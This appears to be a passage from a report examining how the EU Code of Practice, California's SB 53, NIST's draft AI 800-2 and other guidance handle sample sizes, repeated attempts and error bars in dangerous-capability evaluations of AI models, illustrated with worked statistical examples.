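The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer can meet this duty. The Code is voluntary, and developers can show compliance in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission's power to enforce the Act's rules for these models was due to start on 2 August 2026.

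The Code's rule on rigorous evaluations is a single sentence in an appendix, which requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Sample size comes up only in the glossary, in a long list of ways a developer "may" show internal validity. The list starts with "large enough sample sizes" and "measuring statistical significance and statistical power", but also contains inspecting transcripts and keeping test data out of training. A developer could therefore claim internal validity without any statistics. The wording looks deliberate, because the drafters used "e.g." rather than "including", which the same glossary defines as introducing a minimum.

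The Code doesn't define "large enough" either, and what counts as large enough depends on the gap between models the developer needs to detect. With forty tasks like those in the invented suite, a developer can reliably tell two models apart only if their scores differ by at least about 18 points.

The other two requirements correspond to different readings of a score. Reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same data under the same conditions. This is the fixed-suite reading, so a developer could achieve it with many attempts at a handful of tasks. External validity means that results are a fair proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test, which requires the task-population reading. The examples of how to show it cover the test environment, its differences from the real world and its diversity, but not the number of tasks.

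The closest thing to a rule on attempts is a requirement that evaluators have enough time, and enough computing power for repeat runs. The Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, while METR had ten to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1.

#### Margins of error

A developer that follows the Code must leave a safety margin when it judges a risk acceptable, and the margin must account for uncertainty in its assessments. The Code's examples are poor elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. Sampling error surely counts too. In the invented suite, the score is five points below the threshold, but its error bar of ±12.2 points extends past the threshold.

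The rules explicitly mention measurement error only for models that are no riskier than an earlier one. A developer can skip outside evaluation and publication for such a model if it meets several conditions. One is that none of its benchmark scores exceeds that of a "safe reference model" by more than a negligible margin of error.

A more capable model could meet that condition by luck. Suppose a new model is really five points better than the old one at tasks like those in the invented suite, both make ten attempts per task, and their success rates across tasks have a correlation of 0.5. The new model would still score no higher than the old one about 22% of the time. Using several benchmarks makes this less likely, and the Code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors. That is the closest the Code comes to requiring an error bar, and it includes no method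 for calculating one.

#### Who sees the results

Each developer sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, normally by the model's release. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to the risks, a description of the tasks and scoring, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The developer can redact only what national security law requires.

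Five samples show what the tasks are like but provide almost no information about ρ. Five attempts drawn at random from the invented suite's 400 would all come from different tasks 79% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples and a detailed description of the evaluations, so it could probably obtain all five facts.

The public gets much less information. Developers have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results at a high level, which a developer could do without giving any numbers.

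### California's SB 53

SB 53, which California passed in September 2025, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Much of the required content is basic, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law doesn't require developers to report the number of tasks, the number of attempts or any measure of uncertainty.

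The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that presented an error bar calculated for a fixed set of tasks as evidence about new tasks might come close to breaking that rule. But the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and an error bar from a widely used formula would probably qualify.

In *Regulating AI*, the Royal Statistical Society argues that credible regulation would need much deeper statistical scrutiny than most current frameworks have. That seems right, judging by the EU Code and SB 53. SB 53 could still improve statistics indirectly, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national and international standards. A good voluntary standard could therefore acquire some legal weight.

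### NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations

The obvious candidate for such a standard is NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmarks. CAISI presented a draft in January 2026, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments until 31 March. There seems to be no final version yet.

In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University went through the draft's practices in detail. Their account suggests that the draft covers more of the five facts than either the EU Code or SB 53:

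- The number of trials per test item is one of the settings that an evaluator chooses, as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.
- The section on statistical analysis separates variation in the model's answers from variation due to the "hypothetical sampling of test items". These are the attempts and tasks that an error bar can treat as random, and NIST AI 800-3 supplies the formulas.
- Evaluators should "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", which would give readers the outcomes per task.

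The Princeton researchers go further. They want repeated runs to be required rather than optional, and they want reports to include each task's variance across runs. They argue that two models with the same score can fail in different ways, one always on the same tasks and the other unpredictably, and that only the first kind of failure is easy to plan for. In this report's terms, the first model has a higher ρ. In their own study of 14 models, the researchers ran every task five times.

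This is good advice for dangerous-capability suites, where tasks are scarce and testers often can't add more. When more tasks are available, adding them usually improves precision more than repeating existing ones.

CAISI's own July report on GLM-5.2, which omits the number of attempts per task, falls short of the draft.

### Advice from the international network

The US is one of ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which AISI describes as the network's first best-practice guidance, still referred evaluators to the NIST draft in July 2026.

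The network advises evaluators to choose a number of items and trials that balances statistical power against budget, and to prefer varied items so that shared quirks don't distort the results. The document does not cover how to interpret results. It also does not cover tests of agents, which include most of the hacking and AI research tests in system cards, though the network says many of its practices still apply to agents.

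AISI lists what evaluators should share as one of the network's open questions. Canada's department for innovation and science (ISED) answers it in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which gives the clearest official advice on error bars for a general reader. ISED proposes that almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals. It defines the interval as the range of scores to expect if someone repeated the test with a different set of similar questions, which is the task-population reading.

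ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly, with an interval from 74% to 89%. Those limits match the Wilson formula, which assumes that the questions are unrelated. ISED doesn't mention that the interval would be wider if groups of questions were related. With groups of four and the within-group correlation of 0.28 that Miller's figures imply for a mathematics test, it would be about 71% to 91%.

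ISED also warns that a second model with 87 correct answers may be no better, because the two intervals overlap. That is right for 100 questions, since even if the second model got the same 83 right and four more, the difference would arise by chance one time in eight. But overlap is a crude test when both models answer the same questions. With 830 and 870 correct out of 1,000, the intervals would still overlap slightly, yet if the second model got the same 830 right and 40 more, that would be overwhelming evidence that it is better.

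ISED recommends withholding dangerous test content, attack methods and enough of the questions to keep them out of training data, and sharing more with governments and other trusted bodies than with the public. It does not list sample sizes among the things to withhold, and it includes statistical information on uncertainty in the minimum that evaluators should disclose.

### Codes from industry and evaluators

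The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* reflects the thinking of the Forum's members, which are AI developers. It sorts information from biology tests into three tiers:

1. The public gets the general methods, the main findings, an explanation of how the evaluator calculated the results, and the study's limitations, such as low statistical power.
2. Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers, also get the detailed analysis and interpretation, in-depth methods and full threat models.
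3. Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets stay with the developer and the few others who need them.

The tiers don't explicitly cover task or attempt counts. These counts fit best in the public tier, because readers are supposed to be able to assess the calculation critically and can't do so without them. The right tier for per-task outcomes on a private test is less clear, since a developer could reasonably call them detailed analysis and not publish them.

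According to the Frontier Model Forum, some experts want more transparency in every tier when a developer claims that a model lacks a capability. They have a good case, because the upper bound on a null result depends heavily on the tasks, and publishing details of a test that the model always failed would not reveal any successful attacks.

The AI Evaluator Forum has a standard for independent evaluators called AEF-1. SecureBio, which tests models' biological capabilities and helped to develop the standard, has published an account of how it complies. Four of the account's five headings cover access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis and sensitive information. Under the fifth, on transparent methods and results, SecureBio commits to disclosing enough for readers to interpret its results properly, including the tests, settings and scores. It doesn't specifically promise sample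 sizes or error bars, and STREAM has stricter requirements for both.

As one of its additional practices, SecureBio reports only overall summary statistics, so that developers can't identify particular tasks and optimise for them. The concern is reasonable, but the practice limits what readers can learn. The number of tasks with zero successes, one success, and so on is also a summary statistic, and reporting it would let readers estimate ρ.

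SecureBio also keeps some tasks entirely private and checks whether models do worse on them than on the tasks it shares. This is a good way to detect whether a model has trained on the shared tasks, but its reliability also depends on sample size. With 50 tasks in each set, one attempt at each and scores near 50%, a gap of less than about 20 points could be chance.

In August, NTI (2026), a non-profit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, described a working group that may produce more guidance. One of the group's four aims is to make the results of biology evaluations comparable, starting with a full specification of the system and the test procedure.

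### A record of what is missing

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured gaps in reporting across AI benchmarks in general. They combined existing databases into one record of about 102,000 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and checked which fields were filled in.

The minimal check for reproducibility covers temperature and maximum answer length. For tests of agents, it adds the testing software and the evaluation plan and limits. At least one required field was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and the plan and limits were missing for every agent test. Both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, the outside evaluators filled in an average of 16.6% of the basic fields and the developers filled in none.

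These percentages represent fewer separate decisions than the totals suggest. The results came from 30 organisations, and a single organisation that never records the temperature can leave thousands of fields empty. A field can also be empty because the database didn't capture something the tester had published.

The check also doesn't cover the number of tasks, the number of attempts or an error bar, so a result could pass without reporting any of the five facts. The project's website, the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, also calls for developers to disclose the test set and the number of attempts.

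Reuel and colleagues also flag a result when different organisations' scores for the same model and metric differ by more than 5%. This happened in 94 of the 181 groups they could compare. They acknowledge that the flag does not account for sampling variation, which matters a lot for small suites. If two testers with identical set-ups each made one attempt at every task in the invented suite, their scores would differ by more than five points about a quarter of the time.

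The table below compares the texts. "Advised" marks facts that a text recommends without requiring them.

| Text | Binding? | Does the public see the result? | Which of the five facts does it require? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | No, but it is a way to comply with a binding law | Only a summary, and only if necessary; the AI Office gets the full report | A description of the tasks; sample size and power are only examples |
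| SB 53 | Yes | Yes, in summary | None |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | No | Up to the evaluator | None; attempts per task, outcomes per task and both sources of variation advised |
| International network's best practice | No | Up to the evaluator | None; advice on choosing tasks and attempts, but not on publishing the numbers |
| ISED's guidance | No | Yes, except for sensitive details | None; intervals that let the questions vary advised |
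| Frontier Model Forum's tiers | No | General methods, main findings and limitations | None by name |
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Only on evaluators that adopt it | Yes, except for sensitive details | None by name; SecureBio withholds outcomes per task |
| Evaluation Cards | No | Yes | None; test set and number of attempts advised |
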